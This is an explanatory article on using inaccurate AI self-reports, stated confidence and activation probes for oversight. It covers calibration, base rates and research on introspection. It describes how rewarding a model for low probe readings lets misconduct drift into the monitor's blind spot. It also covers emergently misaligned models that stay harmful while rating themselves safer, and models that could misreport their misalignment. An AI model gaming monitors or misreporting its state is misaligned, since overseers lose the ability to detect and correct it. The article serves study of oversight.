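# Using inaccurate AI self-reports and probe readouts for oversight

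## How a wrong indicator can still carry information

Companies now use large language models to write software, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Overseeing such a model means finding out whether it has done, or is about to do, something its developers or users would object to. Reading the model's output often isn't enough, because a false sentence looks the same whether the model internally represented it as false or as true. Overseers therefore also look for evidence about the model's internal state. Any reading that serves as such evidence is an *indicator*, and the *target state* is whatever the overseer wants to learn about, such as deception or a suspicion that the conversation is a test.

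Some indicators are *self-reports*, which are statements by a model about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour, such as its answer when asked whether it cheated on a task. Others come from the model's *activations*. A language model is a stack of layers, and its activations are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer computes for every token. The next layer takes these vectors as its input, and the model's output depends on them.

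A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects texts labeled honest or deceptive, runs the model on them and stores the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high on the deceptive texts and low on the honest ones. A standard formula turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In *steering*, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, which changes what they represent. Researchers can use steering to test an indicator by putting a known state into a model and checking whether the indicator responds.

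Models' self-reports and written descriptions of their activations are often false. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to imitation, since the training data contain many people's accounts of their own minds. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, add that later training can also cause false self-reports, because human raters may reward or penalise particular statements a model makes about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the tools that translate activations into sentences as prone to *confabulation*,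 meaning that they produce fluent, specific claims without access to the facts.

### Content and evidence

A reading can be good evidence even when its *content*, or literal meaning, is false. Its value as evidence depends on how often it occurs when the target state is present compared with when the state is absent.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, uses *reliable misrepresentation* to mean getting things wrong in the same way all the time. Her main example is colour. If physical objects have no colours, as some philosophers hold, then every experience of a tomato as red is false, even though ripe tomatoes consistently produce that experience. A driver who misperceives her car as red can still find it in a car park by looking for red, as long as the car produces the same experience each time.

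Mendelovici also borrows a distinction from testing between a reliable test, which gives much the same result each time, and a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to measure. Some critics of the SAT, a US college admissions test, accept that its scores are stable but deny that they predict success in college. Mendelovici observes that stable scores must still track something, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income. A deception probe that responds dependably to fiction would be reliable in Mendelovici's sense but useless for oversight. For an overseer, an indicator is *reliable* only if its readings depend in a stable way on the target state itself.

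*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) draws a similar distinction between a signal's functional content and its informational content. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call that makes other monkeys run for the trees. The call persists because running helps the monkeys when there is a snake, so its functional content is "snake", even if snakes are rare and many calls are false alarms. Its informational content is only how the probability of a snake changes given the call. Fred Dretske, who brought information theory into the philosophy of mind, held that a signal carries information about a state only if it raises the probability of that state to one. Brian Skyrms, who modelled how signals evolve, counts any change in probability as information. Hardly any indicator of a model's internal state could meet Dretske's standard. By Skyrms's standard, an alarm call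 that is false nine times in ten still carries information if a snake is otherwise present less than one time in ten.

A self-report can also be true without being evidence about the model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. The model would say this whatever its activations were at the time, so we can't learn anything about them from the statement.

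### A worked example

In an invented example, a probe for misconduct scores each of 1,000 transcripts of a model's work either 0.9 or 0.1. Its builders present the score as the probability that the transcript contains misconduct. Human reviewers then read all 1,000 transcripts and determine which ones do.

| Probe reading | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 792 | 800 |
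| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Both readings are wrong as probabilities. Of the 200 transcripts with a reading of 0.9, 60 (30%) are bad, and of the 800 with a reading of 0.1, 8 (1%) are bad. But a transcript with the high reading is still thirty times more likely to be bad than one with the low reading, so an overseer with time for only 200 transcripts could review those with the high reading and find 60 of the 68 bad ones.

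Whether this counts as reliable misrepresentation depends on how one reads the 0.9. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, tightened her definition to require every attribution to be false, after the philosopher Marc Artiga pointed out that the earlier wording covered ordinary alarms with many false positives. If 0.9 means "a 90% chance of being bad", the probe is wrong on all 200 occasions and meets the new definition. If it means "bad", the probe is right 60 times and is an ordinary alarm with many false positives, like the vervets' call.

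The two interpretations point to different kinds of error: *bias*, which follows a pattern, and *noise*, which doesn't. The constant gap between 0.9 and 0.30 is a bias, and an overseer who knows about it can relabel 0.9 as 0.30 and 0.1 as 0.01. The relabelled probe has good *calibration*, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Measures such as expected calibration error average the gaps that remain. Relabelling doesn't remove the false alarms, because 140 acceptable transcripts still have the same label as the 60 bad ones. If nothing distinguishes those 140 from other acceptable transcripts, the error is noise. If most of them were crime stories, for example, part of the error would be bias, and the overseer could correct for it.

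An overseer can sometimes detect bias without knowing which transcripts are bad. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, proves that correctly updated probabilities must average to the starting probability. The relabelled readings average 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068, which matches the 68 bad transcripts in 1,000. The original readings average 0.26, so an overseer with even a rough idea of how common misconduct is would have grounds to distrust them.

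A well-calibrated indicator can still be useless. If a probe read 0.068, the share of bad transcripts, on every transcript, it would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell bad transcripts from acceptable ones. The usual measure of how well an indicator separates the two is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random acceptable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe in the example has an AUROC of 0.87 both before and after relabelling, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

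An overseer who scores only a model's answers can miss information carried by its confidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares what eight models reported after an intervention on their internal computation with what they reported after a matched sham. The reports were indistinguishable from guessing, although linear probes recovered the intervention from the same activations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, against 50% by chance. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answers were exactly at chance, but the confidence attached to them separated interventions from shams at 0.647. This signal is weak, and it appeared in one model.

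### What relabelling preserves

Relabelling a signal's outcomes loses no information, which is a general result in statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treated an experiment as a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each possible state of the world. He showed that a decision-maker can achieve exactly the same results after replacing each outcome with the probabilities of the states that it would imply if all states had started out equally likely. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, it follows that two signals that produce the same distribution of updated beliefs lead every Bayesian decision-maker to the same decisions, however different the signals look. A probe that read "acceptable" on the 200 transcripts and "bad" on the 800 would therefore be just as good, provided that the overseer knew what each label indicated.

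The result covers only one-to-one relabelling. Merging readings can destroy information, and no later processing restores it. QuantEcon gives an instrument with three readings, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Suppose the middle reading is removed and its cases are assigned to the outer readings by coin toss. If both states were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first state given the first reading falls from 86% to 75%. An overseer who reduces a graded probe score to a yes-or-no flag can lose information in a similar way.

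### When bad cases become rarer, and when the probe changes

The label 0.30 is correct for these 1,000 transcripts. To use the probe elsewhere, the overseer has to separate what belongs to the probe from what belongs to the transcripts, and Bayes' rule does this. In the form that compares odds, it reads:

P(bad | 0.9) / P(acceptable | 0.9) = [P(0.9 | bad) / P(0.9 | acceptable)] × [P(bad) / P(acceptable)]

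The last factor is the *prior odds*, the odds that a case is bad before anyone looks at the probe, here 68 to 932. The factor before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the reading occurs in bad cases divided by how often it occurs in acceptable ones. These rates are the *true-positive rate*, 60 out of 68 or 88%, and the *false-positive rate*, 140 out of 932 or 15%, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.9. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives odds of 60 to 140, which is the same 30% probability as before.

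If misconduct becomes ten times rarer while both rates stay the same, 10,000 transcripts again include 68 bad ones. The probe still flags 60 of them, but it also flags about 1,490 of the 9,932 acceptable ones. A reading of 0.9 now means a probability of about 4%, although the probe's likelihood ratio is still 5.9. An overseer who kept only the label 0.30 would overstate the danger almost eightfold. Keeping the two rates would allow the overseer to recompute the label from a new estimate of how common misconduct is. Many people do not make this adjustment, an error that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* calls base-rate neglect. It gives the example of a medical test that is positive for 95% of people with a condition and 5% of those without it. If 1% of people have the condition, a person who tests positive probably does not have it, even though the test's likelihood ratio is 19.

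The probe's accuracy can change too. Suppose the developer replaces the model, and misconduct shows up differently in the new model's activations. The share of bad cases returns to 6.8% and the false-positive rate stays at 15%, but the true-positive rate falls to 15%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a transcript has a 6.8% chance of being bad whether the probe reads 0.9 or 0.1. Relabelling the readings doesn't help, because they no longer carry any information about whether a transcript is bad.

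The original probe flags 200 of every 1,000 transcripts. That number falls to about 155 if misconduct becomes ten times rarer, and to about 150 if the probe stops working while misconduct stays as common as before. An overseer could hardly tell these situations apart from the number of flags alone, and would need fresh transcripts with known answers to find out which has happened.

A graded score also requires checking whether a higher reading always means a worse case. The lecture notes show that this inference is safe for every prior only if the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. A probe could give its highest scores mostly to fiction and somewhat lower ones to real deception. The overseer could then still relabel each band of scores with the observed frequency of deception in it, but a single threshold would pick out the wrong transcripts.

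### Training on the reading

Suppose the developer now rewards the model during training for outputs on which the probe reads 0.1. The model then produces more of these outputs, including more of the kind of misconduct the probe misses. After training, 20 of every 1,000 outputs read 0.9, of which 6 are bad, and 980 read 0.1, of which 62 are bad. The probe flags 90% fewer outputs than before this training, but the total number of bad outputs is the same.

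Outputs that read 0.9 are still bad 30% of the time, so an overseer who audits only flagged outputs, which takes less work, will conclude that the probe works as well as ever. But outputs that read 0.1 used to be bad 1% of the time and are now bad 6.3% of the time, nearly the average for all outputs, and the AUROC has dropped from 0.87 to 0.54. An audit can detect this change only if it includes outputs that the probe passed, even though most of them will be fine. The harm in this example also depends on the probe's errors having a pattern, because purely random errors would leave no blind spot for outputs to drift into.

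Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The regressional form comes from noise, because selecting the outputs with the lowest scores also selects outputs that scored low by luck. The extremal form appears when selection reaches cases far outside the range in which the measure and the goal went together, such as outputs unlike any the builders tested the probe on. In the causal form, changing the score does not change what it was meant to measure. For example, a model may drop wording that the probe responds to but continue the misconduct. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own aims arranges its conduct to score well. The invented probe above failed without such an agent,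 because basing reward on its reading was enough to make it fail.

How much information a signal can carry also depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests align. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains why informative signals cannot last when those interests conflict completely. The receiver would use anything it learned against the sender, so in equilibrium the sender sends nothing informative and the receiver pays no attention. Where interests partly coincide, signals can survive but may carry less information. The comparison fits self-reports fairly well, at least if a developer penalises a model for what it admits. It fits probes less well, because ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping a probe's reading low. That changes if a developer uses the reading to calculate the reward.

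### The missing answer key

All of these calculations assumed that reviewers knew which transcripts were bad. When misconduct leaves a trace, such as a deleted file, reviewers can establish this, but it takes work. Somebody had to check all 800 low readings to learn that 8 were wrong, and so few cases leave the true rate uncertain, roughly between 0.4% and 2%. When the target state is internal, reading more transcripts may not settle whether a reading is wrong. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) starts from the problem that models' claims about themselves are increasingly hard to verify from behaviour alone.

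Researchers therefore construct cases in which they already know the answer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the correct label is the position at which the researchers intervened on the model's activations, or "none" if they left the activations alone. Comșa and Shanahan set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and asked the model whether it was high or low. Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a decision task to give them preferences, then compared those preferences with the models' self-reports. They also found that in models with faithful reports, the decision and the self-report used the model's internal components in more similar ways. If that finding holds more widely, it would offer a way to check a report without having to understand it.

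Perez and Long propose training models on many questions about themselves whose answers are known, hoping that accuracy will carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* checks a model's answers against the assistant's behaviour. Behaviour is a more reliable standard than testimony, but this check covers only states that show up in behaviour.

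Constructed cases may differ from natural ones in ways that affect an indicator's accuracy. Researchers can induce a suspicion of being tested by adding a vector to a model at a chosen strength, but the suspicion does not ordinarily arise that way. A model that lies on instruction may also differ internally from one that lies to get a reward. An indicator with a true-positive rate of 88% on constructed lies could therefore have a rate of 80% or 15% on natural ones. Until someone finds natural cases with known answers, the overseer has to argue for a figure based on how closely the test cases resemble natural ones.

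## Stated confidence and numerical self-ratings

Anyone with an answer key can check whether a model's stated confidence in its answers is calibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, checked 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Their stated confidence was still informative, because answers with higher confidence were right more often.

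The error depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance is calculated from US life tables. For the one-year margin, models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%.

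People show the same pattern. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. Models differ a lot in how noisy the signal is. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty on LifeEval. A slope near 0 means confidence fell in step with accuracy, and a slope near 1 means it hardly responded to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slope of 0.092. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model from Anthropic, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the hard questions. It averaged 80% confidence but scored 53%.

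The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.500 before solving, no better than chance, and 0.791 after. The gain was small for factual recall. An overseer deciding in advance which mathematics problems to send to a stronger model would therefore get little help from Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, although the confidence it states after solving them is fairly informative.

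### Correcting an overconfident model

The standard measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

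In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and only ever states one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 364 | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 300 | 200 | 67% | 67% |

The model is right 79% of the time, and its average confidence is 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.12.

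The last column comes from *temperature scaling*, which adjusts confidence using a single number, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is right, the method converts the confidence to odds, divides the logarithm of the odds by T, and converts the result back. With T = 2, this means taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, or 91%. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, or 67%. This removes nearly all of the calibration error in the table. The correction is less exact in real cases, where researchers choose the T that best fits a set of answers they have already checked.

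*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one fitted constant and adds another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) traces it to 1999 and temperature scaling, which only multiplies, to 2017. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence of 50%, because its log-odds are zero. If a model is right only 30% of the time when it states 50%, only Platt scaling, with its added constant, can correct the error. In tests on models that revise code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that using temperature scaling instead of Platt scaling could raise ECE by as much as 0.18.

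Neither correction changes the order of the answers in the table, so the AUROC stays at 0.67. But if a user wants to double-check every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right, the correction changes which answers she checks. She would check none based on the stated confidence, but with the corrected confidence she would check the 600 answers in the lower two rows and find 175 of the 211 mistakes.

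As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, temperature scaling never changes which option gets the highest probability for a given question. With three or more options, though, it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options.

Some scores combine calibration and ordering. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) used it to compare 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated,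 and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right.

A model's confidence can be informative even when its Brier score is poor. The invented model scores 0.170. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 79% confidence would score slightly better, at 0.166, but its confidence wouldn't help an overseer choose which answers to check. After temperature scaling, the invented model scores 0.156, which is better than the model that always states 79%.

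An overseer with a set of checked answers can use them to fit a correction, which improves ECE more easily than AUROC. Such an overseer should therefore care more about AUROC when choosing between indicators. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares ways of estimating confidence in long chains of reasoning and finds that the method with the best AUROC does not have the best ECE.

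Training can improve how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *ReFIne* (2025) describes training reasoning models to state their confidence along with their answers. The trained models reached an AUROC above 0.7 on two sets of mathematics problems. On one set, the untrained models stated any confidence in under 7% of cases, so part of the benefit was getting the models to state their confidence at all.

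### Corrections on a new task

A correction fitted to one set of questions can worsen a model's calibration on another, because the relation between confidence and accuracy varies with the questions. Given Michael and colleagues' results, a correction fitted to LSAT logic questions would lower the model's confidence, which would make calibration worse on the science questions, where confidence was already too low. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, and proposes adjusting the temperature and the model together during training.

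Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested whether calibration corrections transfer across five open models and three sets of mathematics problems. They measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, without asking it to state a number. One of their methods comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True". Ma and colleagues corrected these scores with Platt or temperature scaling, and also with isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. The corrections greatly reduced ECE on the kind of problem they were fitted to. Transfer to another dataset or model often worked in only one direction, so a correction fitted on dataset A might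 work on dataset B while one fitted on B failed on A.

Isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 graded answers, so refitting may not need much data. If stated confidence behaves like token probabilities, an overseer who moves a model to a new task could grade 50 of its answers there and fit a new correction. This works only if somebody can grade the answers and the model's confidence is still related to its accuracy on the new task. The graded answers would also show whether that relationship remains, though 50 would give only a rough estimate.

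### Ratings with no answer key

Stated confidence is about whether an answer is correct, which a model can judge by rereading the answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that accurate confidence therefore doesn't show that a model knows anything about its own internal operations. Other ratings are supposed to describe an internal state. For example, Anthropic asks its models to rate their own sentiment in its welfare assessments. Researchers can't grade these ratings as right or wrong, so they need another measurement to compare them with.

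Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes for that purpose. They studied eight open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. After every response, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, each from 0 to 9. They asked each question on a separate branch, so that earlier questions and ratings never appeared in the conversation. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which retains more information than the single digit a user would see.

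To build a probe for happiness, they had the model answer neutral questions while instructed to act happy, and again while instructed to act sad. The probe is the direction in the activations from the average sad response to the average happy one. They tested the probes without using any ratings. When they steered a model along a probe's direction, a separate judge model picked out the response steered towards the named state with a median accuracy of 82%. Responses written under an instruction to be in a given state, such as happy or interested, also scored higher on the matching probe in all 32 combinations of model and state.

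The ratings hardly followed the scores from these probes. Over ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores fell. Within a turn, only happiness showed a consistent positive link between the rating and the probe score of the preceding response. Even in the combinations where the link was positive and statistically significant, the probe explained an average of 2% of the variance in the rating.

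Steering gave a more favourable result. Martorell and Bianchi asked the same question about the same conversation while adding the probe's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. A model that merely recited a standard answer would not react this way. However, random directions of the same strength also moved the ratings, which weakens the evidence. In the two models tested with this control, only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than all 20 random ones.

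The ratings were also not specific to the states they were supposed to measure. At the moment of answering, a rating was linked most closely to the probe for its own state, out of four probes, in only 9 of 32 combinations, and chance would give about 8. A finer test, which compared the strength of the links with that under a shuffled assignment of probes to states, found a slight preference for the right probe. In one LLaMA model, the happiness rating was linked far more strongly to the interest probe (0.77) than to the happiness probe (0.10). The models' ratings of the user's state tracked their self-ratings almost as closely as their ratings of "the assistant" did.

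This defect is harder to correct than overconfidence. An overseer could fit a curve from happiness ratings to happiness probe scores, but it would be accurate only while interest and happiness occurred together in the same proportions. If later conversations were absorbing but sad, the ratings might rise, and the correction would turn them into a confident report of happiness.

### When asking changes the state

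The rating followed the probe much more closely when Martorell and Bianchi read the probe after the question, at the token where the answer begins. In the combinations with a significant positive link, the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in the rating, nearly seven times as much as before the question. To find out why, they compared that reading with one taken at the same position after the user's real next message. The rating question had shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, with no mention of feelings, shifted it just as far.

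The shift varied between conversations, so an overseer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but the score after a rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary response. The rating question had removed most of the differences between conversations that an overseer would want to measure. Asking it on a copy of the conversation leaves the original undisturbed, but the rating still comes from the disturbed copy.

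It is less clear whether the question changes the model's state or only the probe's reading. All the questions, including the one about length, used one template and asked only for a number. The probes came from ordinary responses, so part of the shift might reflect a model preparing to print a digit. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe read at that point may pick up the rating itself, which would also inflate the agreement between the two. They did not test other formats or let the models reason before answering. On either interpretation, they could infer very little from the number about the probe's reading a moment earlier.

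Martorell and Bianchi tested models that were small by current standards and compressed to 4-bit precision. Within the LLaMA and Gemma families, larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the state before the question, and no more specific to the right probe, than smaller models' ratings. It is not safe to assume that this trend holds for models many times larger. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found at most moderate correlations between sentiment ratings and emotion probes, but according to Martorell and Bianchi, it read the probes only after the question. An overseer with access to activations could read a probe before asking anything and treat the rating as a separate, weaker indicator.

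### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Harmfulness is easier to check than happiness, because it shows in what a model writes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They trained each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign the models with further training on correct answers or secure code.

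At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts. The model answered each prompt ten times, another copy of GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. The researchers also had the models assess themselves in four formats. In three of them, a model chose between "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, or said how well a statement described it. In the fourth and least direct, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and the other for "harmful".

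Before any of this training, the models scored 0.07 or 0.08 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated themselves between 0.00 and 0.06. The table gives the later scores.

| Model and training data | Harmfulness, misaligned | Harmfulness, realigned | Self-rating, misaligned | Self-rating, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
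| Nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Full, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

All six models rated themselves as much more harmful after the bad training, even though the prompt included no examples of their behaviour. Across all 15 versions, including the originals, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. A developer who saw a model's self-rating jump from 0.00 to 0.64 during training would have good reason to stop and investigate.

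A fall in the self-rating is much weaker evidence that the problem is gone. The small trivia models were nearly as harmful after realignment as before, although their self-ratings had dropped by more than half. Among the four realigned small models, the nano trivia model was the most harmful but gave itself the lowest rating, and the two less harmful code models rated themselves higher. An overseer who used these ratings to decide which models to retest first would have started with the code models.

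The way Vaugrante and colleagues scored harmfulness may account for part of the gap. Suppose realignment cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 50% to 15%. The chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful falls only from nearly 100% to 80%. A self-rating that followed the model's typical behaviour would then drop sharply while the benchmark score fell much less. Averaging the scores over all ten answers would show whether this explains part of the gap. The self-ratings also depended on format. The misaligned trivia models rated themselves most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number, so a correction fitted to one format may not suit another.

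### Introspection or a learned description

A model might rate itself as harmful because it has some access to the processes that produce its harmful answers. Alternatively, training on bad examples might have separately taught it to behave like a harmful character and to describe itself as one. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that they can't exclude the second explanation, since they didn't look inside the models. The self-ratings followed behaviour in both directions, which they count in favour of a consistent internal representation. But realignment could have restored the old self-description along with the old behaviour, so the reversal would be expected under either explanation.

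For monitoring, the difference matters most when something changes a model's behaviour but not its self-description. A self-description learned in training can become outdated, which seems to have happened with the realigned trivia models, unless the scoring explains their results. A report that depended on the harmful process itself would change along with that process. A model with a reason to lie could falsify either kind of report, and Vaugrante and colleagues warn that such a model could misreport its misalignment even if it could detect it.

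Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something more detailed than a general tendency. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 invented tasks in which the model chose on behalf of a character, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and worked out which option someone with those weights would prefer. They then trained the models on 50 such choices per character, without including the weights in the training data.

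After this training, Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model was using from 5,000 new choices. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense about flats. For the original models, which had never seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

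Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also tested choices for 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine. The same kind of training raised those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result matters more for oversight, since developers mostly want to know about motives they didn't put into a model on purpose. But it is also easier to explain without introspection. A model that uses common sense to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean could use the same common sense to guess what mattered in the choice. The random preference weights ruled out this explanation for the earlier characters, but the new characters had no such weights.

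| Reported weights compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices, instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports, instilled weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Before training on reports, imagined preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After training on reports, imagined preferences | 0.71 | 0.70 |

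Correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size could still have a correlation of 1. An overseer could correct that error by rescaling the reports, just as temperature scaling corrects overconfidence. The remaining scatter is harder to correct. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, a model with a correlation of 0.54 would get the direction of a preference right about two times in three, and one with a correlation of 0.74 about three times in four. Reports this accurate could suggest which attributes to test by changing them one at a time and watching the model's choices, but they would be poor grounds for concluding that a model gives no weight to, say, an applicant's age.

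Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Training the models on the choices may have led them, as a side effect, to report the matching weights without consulting the process that makes the choices. Atkinson and colleagues' finding that decisions and faithful reports use more similar internal components fits introspection somewhat better, but shared components could also mean that both draw on one stored description. A stronger test would use steering, with no further training, to change the weights a trained model uses in its choices and see whether its reports changed to match.

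## Models that notice a planted concept but name the wrong one

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-reports with a method called *concept injection*. He steered a model towards a concept such as "bread" and asked whether it noticed anything unusual and, if so, what.

### How concept injection works

To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a vector v that stands for bread and not for the request in general. While the model processed a different prompt, he multiplied v by a strength α and added it to the activations h at the same layer:

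h′ = h + αv

This second prompt doesn't mention bread. It tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues while the model answers.

Another model grades the answer. To succeed, the tested model must answer coherently, report that it detected a planted concept and name the right one. It must report the detection before mentioning the concept, which excludes cases where it starts talking about bread and then infers from its own words that something is wrong.

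Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. A model's description of its state must be accurate, must change if the state changes, and must not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of being in that state, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation. If someone steers a model towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because steering made that the most likely next word. Asking whether it notices an injected thought is a harder test, because steering towards "love" would not obviously make the answer "yes" more likely. Lindsey regards success on this test as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

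Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without an injection. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reproduced the 20% rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

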